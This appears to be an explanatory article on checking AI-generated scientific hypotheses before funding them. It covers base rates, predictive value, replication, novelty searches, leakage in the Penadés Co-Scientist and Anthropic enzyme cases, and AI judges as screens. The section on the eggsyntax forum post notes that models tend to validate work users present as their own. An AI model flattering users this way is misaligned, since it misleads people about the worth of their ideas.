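# Validating hypotheses proposed by AI before they shape research agendas

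## What AI-proposed hypotheses are and why they need checking

An AI-proposed hypothesis is a testable claim that was first proposed by a language model or a system built on one. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. They can write hypotheses for any field that has a literature, such as that an existing drug slows liver scarring, that a reworded letter gets more people to vote, or that a certain kind of training makes a chatbot less honest. Validating a hypothesis means finding out whether it is true, and how sure one can be, before people plan their work around it.

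Scientists had more ideas than they could test long before computers, but a model can now write a plausible hypothesis in minutes, complete with a mechanism and references. The experiment that would check it takes about as long as it always did. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawn from interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, starts from Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. In those terms, AI systems have made conjectures abundant and fairly easy to produce, but refuting them still takes slow physical work.

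A hypothesis is a claim that has not yet been tested. A test result is what one experiment or analysis showed, which may partly reflect chance or error. An established finding is a claim that has held up in several tests by different people using different methods, so others can build on it without redoing the work.

Google DeepMind's account of its own system, Co-Scientist, illustrates the difference between a hypothesis and a result. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance, and had not yet published the answer. In 2024, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's finding that some of these bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to move between host species.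 Penadés could recognise the right answer because his lab had already done the experiments. Someone without those results would still have had to test the explanations to find out which was correct.

People more often confuse a test result with a finding. Two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist picked against liver scarring worked in assays on human liver cells, but that test result is far from enough to establish a treatment. The developers of Robin, another system of cooperating AI agents, similarly caution that the treatments it suggested would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to a press release on Nature Asia.

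Funders can commit money to a hypothesis before anyone has tested it. Google DeepMind gives independent scientists access to Co-Scientist, together with funds for the laboratory experiments that its hypotheses call for. This isn't improper, since somebody has to pay for a test before there can be a result. But the bench time and technician's months spent on an agent's top-ranked idea are unavailable for other people's ideas, and the ranking came before the evidence. In its essay, Google DeepMind also asks how a national funder should fit a field's top hypotheses into its strategy if agents propose them, each with a very expensive plan for testing, but leaves the question open. A proposal alone can therefore shift a research agenda, meaning the set of questions on which a lab, field or funder spends its time and money.

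### Where the hypotheses come from

Many systems start from published papers. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* (Hasib, Jo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 83 papers on AI for discovery and describes the usual steps. The system breaks a researcher's question into narrower queries, then collects papers by keyword, by similarity of meaning, or by following citations to and from a paper. It uses these papers to summarize what scientists know and identify gaps, and the language model writes candidate hypotheses to fill those gaps. Scideator, one of the systems reviewed, has a model produce pairs of a purpose and a mechanism from related papers, then searches again with each pair.

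*Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation* (Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that use a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts, such as genes, drugs and diseases, and whose links are the relations that papers report between them. Suppose papers link a drug to a protein and the protein to a disease, but none links the drug to the disease. The missing link is a candidate hypothesis. It will come with good references, but these can mislead because they support the two known links and are not direct evidence for the third.

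The existing literature also limits the hypotheses that AI proposes. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that language models tend to reproduce established patterns of knowledge. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own preprints. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a claim that some effect does not exist, though people propose them more freely. Anyone reviewing a batch of AI proposals should therefore expect nearly all of them to claim that an effect exists.

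Other systems start from a dataset. AstroAgents, an astrobiology system covered in Hasib and colleagues' review, uses an agent to search mass-spectrometry data, which record the molecules in a sample, for patterns in a family of carbon compounds, and then builds hypotheses from those patterns. LLM-Feynman selects features from physical data and fits equations to them. Such hypotheses are based on measurements from the start, which is an advantage over hypotheses built from a chain of citations. But they fit their data because they were derived from it, and some of the patterns may be due to chance. Twenty variables make 190 pairs, and if each unrelated pair has a one-in-twenty chance of looking related, a search through all of them will turn up nine or ten false relationships on average. A pattern therefore has to be tested on different data from the data that suggested it.

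A newer design uses a group of agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. An agent here is a language model with a goal, tools such as web search, and the ability to carry out a plan in steps. The best-known example is the system Penadés used, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes its parts. A supervisor agent breaks the scientist's goal into tasks and distributes them. The generation agent proposes hypotheses from literature and data, and the proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search does not keep returning to the same idea. A reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a peer reviewer would. The ranking agent runs what Google DeepMind calls a tournament of ideas, which compares hypotheses in pairs and uses simulated debates to help decide which is better. An evolution agent refines and combines the leading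 hypotheses and enters the results in the tournament. Finally, the meta-review agent synthesises the points raised in the debates and writes the proposal that the scientist reads.

The tournament ranks ideas with Elo ratings, which come from chess. When two ideas are compared, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and an upset changes the ratings more than an expected win does. In the standard version, an idea rated A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against an idea rated B, so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. Enough comparisons produce a rough ranking of thousands of candidates without anyone having to score each on an absolute scale.

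Google DeepMind took the principle from AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its earlier programs for the games of Go and StarCraft II. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rule exists for two rival hypotheses about liver cells, so the winner is whichever one the models preferred after the debate. A high rating therefore reflects the models' preferences. It may also indicate that a hypothesis is true, but how reliably it does so needs to be measured.

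Google DeepMind also writes that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses. This means checking claims against the literature and databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. These checks can catch a hypothesis that contradicts known facts, but they can't show that a new hypothesis is true, because it wouldn't be new if the answer were already in the database. They also miss some errors. Vivek Natarajan, one of the system's leads, told the interviewers for *Conjecture Machines* that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and that finding it can take a scientist with deep expertise.

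### More proposals than tests

The most direct figures on the imbalance come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT research group FutureTech. It combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. Of those scientists, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

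The same scientists like the tools. *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports an average net saving of just under seven hours a week, counting only those who said they saved time. Codreanu told Hall that, among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. These figures cover all AI outputs, including code, so they don't measure the time spent on hypotheses specifically.

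The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be over-represented. All of the respondents worked in the United States or the United Kingdom. A random sample of 637 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, but that margin covers only the chance variation in random sampling, and the panels were not random samples. The answers also rely on memory, since nobody counted the hypotheses in anyone's backlog, and a scientist's backlog may have grown for reasons other than AI. Most of the authors work for companies that make these tools, although such companies would be unlikely to want findings of growing backlogs and hours of checking.

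Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not looked at the quality of the waiting hypotheses. This gap matters more for validation than the previous one. Codreanu suspects that most of the hypotheses are plausible enough to deserve a place in the queue, and that may be right, but the 41% would be the same whether they were mostly true or mostly false.

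Other evidence supports the survey's findings. Of the 83 papers that Hasib and colleagues reviewed, 50 got as far as generating ideas or hypotheses and only 16 went on to testing. Their corpus ends in July 2025, and systems have improved since. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific research question, they typically brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. So AI proposals have the most influence while an agenda is still open. This pattern may not hold for scientists at large, because the users had enrolled in OpenAI's plan for academic researchers and all three authors work for OpenAI.

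The size of the imbalance depends on how much time and money a test takes. In mathematics, a researcher can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check every step. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) credits inexpensive verification of this kind for the progress of methods that generate and score many candidates. In biomedicine, tests are slow and expensive, and their results are only partially informative. Zitnik acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but still calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "often anecdotal". Stanford HAI's yearly review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, likewise states that experimental validation "remains expensive and time-consuming".

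Some researchers want to bring the mathematician's advantage to other sciences. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes a system in which an AI writes its reasoning in Lean and lists every assumption that the human did not supply. The human then approves or rejects each one. This would remove errors of derivation, but evidence would still be needed to establish whether the approved assumptions are true. For most hypotheses in medicine or social science, the doubt is about those assumptions.

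### How many of the hypotheses that pass are true

When there are far more hypotheses than researchers can test, it matters a great deal how strongly a passed test supports a hypothesis. That depends on three quantities, and people tend to look at only one of them.

The usual statistical test computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those seen if there were no effect. The hypothesis passes if the p-value falls below the significance level, a threshold that the researchers fixed in advance. The significance level is the chance that the test passes a false hypothesis, and by convention it is often 5%. Power is the chance that the test passes a true hypothesis. It rises with sample size and effect size, and 80% is a common target. The base rate is the share of proposed hypotheses that are true before anyone tests them.

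A funder wants to know something else, namely how many of the hypotheses that passed are true. That share is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × significance level)

The positive predictive value is the number of true hypotheses that pass divided by the total number that pass. One minus this value corresponds to the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported as positive.

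If 1,000 hypotheses are tested with 80% power at a 5% significance level and the base rate is 10%, then 100 of them are true and 80 of those pass. Of the 900 false ones, 5%, or 45, also pass, so 64% of the 125 that pass are true. If the base rate is 2%, only 20 hypotheses are true and 16 of those pass, along with 49 of the 980 false ones, so about 25% of the hypotheses that pass are true. The test is the same in both cases, but someone who reads "significant at the 5% level" as "95% likely to be true" would be wrong by 31 percentage points in the first case and by about 70 in the second.

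This is why generating hypotheses so easily is a statistical problem as well as a practical one. If a system adds many proposals and most are false, the base rate of true hypotheses drops, and every later "significant" result is less likely to be true, even if the laboratory work is just as careful. A screen that raised the base rate from 2% to 4% before any testing would raise the share of passing hypotheses that are true from 25% to 40%.

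Power and the significance level also affect the share of passing hypotheses that are true. With a base rate of 10% but power of only 20%, as in a study with far too few subjects, 20 true hypotheses pass alongside the same 45 false ones, and the share falls to 31%. With a base rate of 2%, a stricter significance level of 0.5% lets about five false hypotheses pass instead of 49 and raises the share to 77%, provided the samples are large enough to keep power at 80%.

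The base rate for AI proposals differs by field and by system, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers can estimate it from the confirmation rate, the share of tested proposals that passed a stated test, as long as every test is on record, including the failures. Subtracting the significance level from the confirmation rate, then dividing by the power minus the significance level, gives the base rate. In the examples above, confirmation rates of 12.5% and 6.5% give base rates of 10% and 2%. The estimate can be very imprecise, though. A batch of entirely false hypotheses would still have a confirmation rate of about 5%, and at a rate of 6.5%, even 1,000 tests would only narrow the base rate to between about zero and 4%. Published accounts of AI hypotheses usually rest on far fewer tests.

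A high base rate of true hypotheses is not a goal in itself. Gamble reports that about half of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Safer hypotheses are more often true, so more of those that pass a check will be true, but the field will learn less from each.

The most effective way to raise a low positive predictive value is to retest whatever passed the first test. If the second test is independent of the first and has the same power and significance level, the numbers change as follows.

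| For 1,000 hypotheses | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass the first test | 80 | 16 |
| False hypotheses that pass the first test | 45 | 49 |
| Share of passes that are true | 64% | 25% |
| True hypotheses that pass both tests | 64 | 12.8 |
| False hypotheses that pass both tests | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| Share of double passes that are true | 97% | 84% |

Each passed test multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by power divided by significance level, here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, which become 16 to 49 after one pass and 256 to 49 after two. Only 125 or 65 hypotheses need the second test, instead of 1,000, but a fifth of the true hypotheses that passed the first test fail the second.

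That calculation assumes the tests are independent, meaning that a false hypothesis that passed once has only the usual 5% chance of passing again. This holds if the hypothesis first passed by chance, but not if it passed because of a bias that is also present in the new data. Suppose patients who take a certain drug are healthier to begin with, so the drug seems to prevent a disease. A second analysis of the same records, or of another hospital's records with the same kind of patients, will find the same false effect.

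If 20 of the 45 false passes in the first column came from a bias of this sort and the second test shares it, all 20 pass again, together with about one of the other 25. The share of true hypotheses among the double passes is then 75% instead of 97%. In the second column, 20 such cases among the 49 lower the share from 84% to 37%. If somebody reruns the same analysis on the same data, everything that passed before passes again, and the share stays where it was after the first test. Asking a language model to check its own hypothesis a second time has the same problem, to the extent that both answers draw on the same mistaken belief. A useful replication therefore changes whatever might have gone wrong in the original, whether that is the data, the method of measurement, the analyst or the model.

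### The order of the checks

The checks run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that the early ones spare the later ones work.

1. State the hypothesis precisely enough that some possible result would count against it.
2. Check that it is new, and that the answer was not already in the material the system had read.
3. Screen the proposals, with AI judges, human experts or both, to raise the base rate among those that go forward.
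4. Test the survivors on data or in experiments that played no part in suggesting them, with the analysis and the significance level fixed beforehand.
5. Replicate what passes, in a way that does not share the first test's likely errors.
6. Decide whether the hypothesis, with the evidence it now has, deserves money and follow-up work.

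## Stating the hypothesis and checking that it is new

Suppose a language model, asked how to raise cancer screening rates, proposes that "personalised messaging may enhance patient engagement with preventive care". No experiment could contradict this, because "may" allows for no effect and "engagement" could mean opening a message, ringing the clinic or turning up for screening. An analyst who tries five such measures in three age groups runs 15 tests. If the tests are independent and the messages do nothing, there is a 54% chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level.

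Before testing the proposal, somebody has to make the decisions that its wording avoided.

| Element | In the proposal | In the rewritten hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "patient" | Adults aged 50 to 74 who have had a bowel cancer test kit at home for 60 days without returning it |
| Variables | "personalised messaging", "engagement" | A text message that names the patient's own doctor, compared with the standard text; whether the laboratory receives the kit within 90 days |
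| Direction | "enhance" | More kits come back after the text with the doctor's name |
| Smallest effect that matters | None | 2 percentage points, for example from 30% to 32% |
| Rival explanation | None | Any extra reminder would work equally well |
| Result that would refute it | None | A 95% confidence interval that lies wholly below 2 points |

The smallest effect that matters is a practical judgement, not a statistical one. Here it is the smallest gain that would lead the screening programme to change its texts. It also largely determines how many people the test needs. For 80% power at a 5% significance level, each group needs about 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)² people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two return rates. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% takes about 8,400 people per group, while detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400.

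With 8,400 people per group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, extends about 1.4 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.2 points gives an interval from −1.2 to 1.6, which refutes the hypothesis. An estimate of 2.5 gives 1.1 to 3.9, so the named text works, though its benefit could be under 2 points. An estimate of 1 gives −0.4 to 2.4, which is inconclusive. If nobody had fixed a smallest effect, a supporter of the hypothesis could respond to any disappointing result by saying that the true effect was too small for the trial to detect.

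If one group got a text naming their doctor and the other got nothing, a higher return rate might only show that reminders work. To rule out that rival explanation, both groups need a text on the same day, with the doctor's name as the only difference.

### What to record

The person running the check should store the final wording with a dated account of where the hypothesis came from:

- the model and version, the date, and the date at which its training data end
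- the full prompt, who wrote it, and what that person already knew about the answer
- every source the system retrieved and every database or tool it used
- how many hypotheses it generated, how many were dropped, at what stage and for what reason
- any changes that people made to the wording afterwards

People most often leave out the number of hypotheses they dropped. Suppose a laboratory reports that three of its four AI-proposed hypotheses passed their tests. If it tested only those four, the confirmation rate is an impressive 75%. If it tested 60 and wrote up four, the rate is 3 in 60, or 5%, no better than if every hypothesis were false. Proposals dropped before testing don't change the rate, but they show which hypotheses it applies to. If an expert picked the four from 200 proposals, three passes are little evidence about the other 196. A laboratory that keeps the rejects can test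 a random sample of them to find out whether the expert's selection helped.

### Two procedures for vetting a proposal

*NOVA-Test*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, builds some of these requirements into a filter with three gates. Many AI ideas apply a solution from one problem to another by analogy, so the first gate checks whether the two problems match in structure. The second finds the nearest earlier work and examines how the hypothesis relates to it. The third requires an explicit plan for falsifying the hypothesis. For 12 open problems in machine learning and computer science, the study compared hypotheses produced with the gates, from a single prompt, and with a literature search.

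| Judged score | With the three gates | Single prompt | Literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.88 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| Technical specificity | 4.54 | 3.21 | 3.00 |
| Falsifiability | 4.79 | 4.46 | 4.21 |

These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the scores come from judging written hypotheses, not from experiments, so they don't show whether hypotheses that pass the gates are more often true. The gates made the most difference to specificity. On falsifiability, even hypotheses from the single prompt scored 4.46, which suggests that a model will readily produce something that looks like a refuting test.

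The study also compared the hypotheses with 488 earlier works and labelled 10 of the 12 gated ones "plausibly novel", against 3 of the 12 from literature search. The gated hypotheses had an advantage, since one of the gates already screens for closeness to earlier work. The low figure for literature search is more useful, because it shows that reading the field first doesn't guarantee that a system's hypotheses will be novel. It may even pull the system's ideas toward what it has just read.

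A second procedure is for people who have become convinced, often during a long chatbot conversation, that they have made a breakthrough. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends starting with a different model, using a new account or turning off all memory and personalisation. The user attaches a summary of the work and asks for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is, because models tend to validate work that users present as their own. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and shouldn't take any criticism back to the original chatbot, which may explain it away.

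If the idea survives, its owner states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designs an experiment that could show it to be false, and preregisters the prediction and planned analysis by filing a dated copy before collecting data. Then they run the experiment. If it would cost too much, eggsyntax advises narrowing the hypothesis to something testable. Finally, they write up the work as briefly and plainly as possible, with links to the critique, preregistration, raw data and analysis, and only then ask scientists for feedback.

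The fresh model is a good check on flattery because its context doesn't include the long conversation in which the first model agreed with the user. It is less useful for catching factual errors, which the two models may share. The post gives no figures on how many bad ideas the procedure catches.

One commenter objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment, such as exploratory surveys of data or the building of instruments. The commenter thought it fairer to ask that people know the state of the art and have worked to make their idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the stricter rule, because readers who had been fooled would assume that any exemption applied to them. A funder has less reason to worry about that. It can pay for an exploratory search and still ask what result would refute any claim the search produces. Another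 commenter noted that the post says little about related work, which they had found one of the most productive things to ask a model about.

### Searching for earlier work

Missing an earlier paper can be expensive as well as embarrassing. If someone has already tested the hypothesis and it failed, the laboratory will pay to find that out again.

Different fields use different terms for the same idea, so searching for the hypothesis in its own words is only a first step. It helps to break the hypothesis into a cause, a mechanism and an effect, and to search for each combination in the vocabulary of neighbouring fields. In the screening example, the mechanism is that people respond more readily to a request from someone they know. Searching for text messages and bowel cancer kits would miss survey research that has tested whether it matters who signs the letter that comes with a questionnaire.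 Once a search finds a close match, its reference list and the later papers that cite it are usually more useful than further keyword searches.

Journals are also incomplete, particularly for ideas that didn't work. Trial registries, preprints, doctoral theses, conference abstracts, patents and lists of funded grants all include work that hasn't appeared in a journal. Two or three specialists can often say within a day whether they have seen the idea before, or seen it fail. The record should state only where and when someone searched, what the closest earlier work was, and how the hypothesis differs from it.

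For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 50 research documents written by AI systems to 13 experts. They asked the experts to assume that each document might be plagiarised and to look for the source, rather than to rate its novelty. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper so closely that the methods matched one to one, or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the source papers' authors. The documents did not credit the originals. In a separate experiment, automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching ideas that a model had deliberately copied and reworded.

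With only 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%, and newer systems may do better or worse. The study's design is useful even if the figure changes. eggsyntax mentions blind tests in which human judges rated models' ideas at or above the human level. Judges can rate an idea as highly novel simply because they haven't read the paper it came from, and instructing them to find that paper gives them a reason to look for it.

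### Leakage and the Penadés case

Whether a hypothesis is true, whether it is new, and whether the AI system reached it independently are separate questions, but people have confused them in two prominent cases. A system can, for example, work out for itself something that others already knew. Independence depends on whether there was leakage, meaning that the answer, or information close to it, reached the system before the test. The leaked information could have been in the training text, a paper the system retrieved, the wording of the prompt, or earlier conversations with users.

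The explanation that Co-Scientist gave José Penadés was true, as far as his laboratory's experiments could establish. How new it was depends on what his group had already published. The explanation concerned a family of DNA elements that sit in bacterial chromosomes and travel between cells in virus-like particles. Each particle has a shell that holds the DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and the tail largely determines which bacteria the particle can enter.

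In 2023 Alqurainy and colleagues, from Penadés's group, published *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature* in *Cell Host & Microbe*. The paper reported that these elements make their own shells but take their tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The group had not yet published its finding that the elements use tails from phages of different host species, which explains how the same element turns up in several kinds of bacteria. In March 2025 Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* that the system had been given the 2023 paper. Penadés told him that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

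According to Google DeepMind, Penadés first thought that someone had got into his computer, so he emailed the company, which confirmed that the system had not seen his files. If one accepts the company's word, the unpublished manuscript was not a source, but the published paper could have been. A reader who knew that the elements take tails, and that tails determine the host, would have needed only a small further inference to reach the hypothesis.

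A short step can still be valuable, and Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved Penadés's team years. But the system completed an argument whose main parts were already published, on a question posed by someone who knew where the argument led. Penadés told the BBC in February 2025 that the team had never thought of one of the other four explanations and had begun to work on it. That explanation received far less attention than the match, but it is a better test of the system because the laboratory had no answer that could have leaked.

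### The Anthropic DNA pattern

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that the company's model Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system" with only high-level direction from its scientists. Humans chose to focus the search on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

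Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, collecting more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picking out 3,500 candidate systems and writing reports on 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase from a phage. 张's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, recounts how the agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the system to human reviewers as new.

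Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a neighboring partner gene and the array of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system adapted for gene editing, which scientists also first noticed as a strange set of repeats. Human scientists in Anthropic's laboratory found that the array produces distinct short RNA molecules when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

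The array is therefore real, and anyone with the sequence can check it. The search covered 3,500 candidates, so a pattern that arises by chance in one candidate out of a thousand would appear three or four times. A long, regular array that also produces RNA is unlikely to have arisen by chance, but the same can't be assumed of every oddity in the 20 reports. What ART does is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report as stating that its authors "have not shown that the RT is active", where RT is the enzyme.

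Much of the argument over the word "discovery" was about this gap. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota likewise told CNN that the results were preliminary and demonstrated no gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the manuscript for Anthropic, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth following up. These views are compatible because the agents found a pattern that deserves an experiment, but the idea that the short RNAs guide the enzyme to a target is still a hypothesis.

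How much the agents did alone is less clear than the announcement suggests. Anthropic wrote that its scientists' involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report describes a search that ran without human intervention, followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said the systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them.

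Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the pattern was new. He told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes since 2022, when he first came across them in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. The team called the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. It had also regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. He later told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own.

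Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It denied that Claude had learned from Mestre's conversations, saying that the model was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The company had already acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a somewhat similar system.

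The statement about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, because the array may have been new to the literature but already familiar to Mestre's team in Copenhagen, whose work was unpublished. Other specialists may also have known of it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". No literature search could have found the Copenhagen work, and a search for one team's name for the enzymes would not have turned up the other's. Asking people who study phage enzymes might have uncovered the work. Finding it matters more to a funder than who gets the credit, because Mestre's team may hold years of results that would change which experiment on ART is worth doing next.

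If true, the denial about training would rule out the most worrying route, but outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data to confirm it. Mestre does not allege that the company took his work deliberately and, according to Recul, says he can't show that it did. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

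The best evidence for independence is in the agents' logs. Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, which they trace to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. An agent that can see repeats doesn't need a leaked manuscript to find them, and two groups looking through phage genomes could easily notice the same conspicuous array. However, the logs can't rule out that something in the training text made the agent more inclined to look there. Nobody outside has yet been able to compare Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's material, so the question remains open.

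### How much a rediscovery proves

When a system reaches an answer that scientists already hold, how much this should raise trust in its next proposal depends on how likely a match was anyway.

Suppose a strong system would reach the answer to a hard question unaided half the time, and a weak one 5% of the time. If the answer has leaked, either system produces it 90% of the time. Someone who initially gives a 20% chance that the system is strong should revise that chance as follows after seeing one match.

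| Chance that the answer leaked | Chance of a match, strong system | Chance of a match, weak system | Chance that the system is strong, after one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| 10% | 54% | 13.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% | 47.5% | 27% |

Without leakage, a match is ten times as likely from a strong system as from a weak one. With a 50% chance of leakage, it is only about one and a half times as likely, so the observer learns very little from the match. The possibility of leakage weakens the case for trusting the system on unanswered questions, though it doesn't make the hypothesis itself any less true.

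Selective reporting weakens this evidence further. If ten laboratories try a weak system on their own unpublished results, there is a 40% chance that at least one sees a match without any leakage, and that laboratory is more likely than the others to report its result. Counting every attempt would correct for this, which is another reason to record the failures.

Leakage is often partial, as in the Penadés case, and then it helps to compare the output with the closest thing the system had seen. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) criticizes researchers who used a model trained on genetic sequences to design new phages. The critique compares their model to a language model fine-tuned on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then prompted with that poem's opening line. If the language model responds with verses about a man and an albatross,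 this shows that it knows the poem but gives little evidence about whether it can write another.

Several precautions make a rediscovery more informative. Evaluators can use a model whose training ended before the relevant papers appeared, and limit its searches to material from before the same cutoff. Someone who doesn't know the answer can write the prompt, since an expert who knows it may include the decisive clue without noticing. They can also repeat the run without the paper that comes closest to the answer. If Co-Scientist had still ranked the stolen-tails hypothesis first without the 2023 paper in its training data or searches, the match would have been much stronger evidence.

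Testing the system on a question that has no answer yet is better than any of these precautions. The evaluators can have the system state a hypothesis and the result that would refute it, record the date, and then run the experiment. The outcome can't have leaked to the system if nobody has done the experiment, though a hint from someone's unpublished preliminary data could still help it.

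## Screening proposals with AI judges and human experts

A batch of precisely stated, apparently new hypotheses may still be far too large to test. Screening means reading the hypotheses and choosing which to test, without collecting new data. The screener can be a human expert or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores hypotheses for soundness, novelty or truth. A useful screen raises the base rate, the share of hypotheses reaching the laboratory that are true.

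How far it does so depends on the screen's recall, which is the share of true hypotheses it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of false ones it rejects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are true and the judge accepts all 100. In the last column below, the accepted hypotheses are then tested with 80% power at a 5% significance level.

| Specificity of the judge | False hypotheses accepted | Base rate after the screen | Share of test passes that are true |
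|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 900 | 10% | 64% |
| 0.17 | 747 | 12% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 450 | 18% | 78% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 53% | 95% |

Passing a screen multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by recall / (1 − specificity). This factor is about 1.2 at a specificity of 0.17 and 2 at 0.50, while a single test with these settings multiplies the odds by 16. But a model can read a thousand proposals in an afternoon, so even a factor of 2 may be useful, particularly for a laboratory that can run only a few tests.

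Screening can't show that a hypothesis is true. At a specificity of 0.50, 82% of the hypotheses the judge accepts are false. Better benchmarks won't remove this limit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, points out that neither a benchmark nor an AI reviewer can certify a hypothesis when no paper has reported the discovery, nobody has run the relevant experiment, and no test is ready to run. An agent that analyses existing data can do more, but then it is testing the hypothesis, not just screening it.

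### Asking models whether a medical claim is true

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 17 causal hypotheses from earlier work on diabetic patients who kept returning to the emergency room. One hypothesis was that poor blood return from the legs causes chronic foot ulcers. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses to be supported and six unsupported. Each model had to answer yes or no, and to back each yes with three scientific papers, including links, abstracts and supporting quotations. The models' specificity ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

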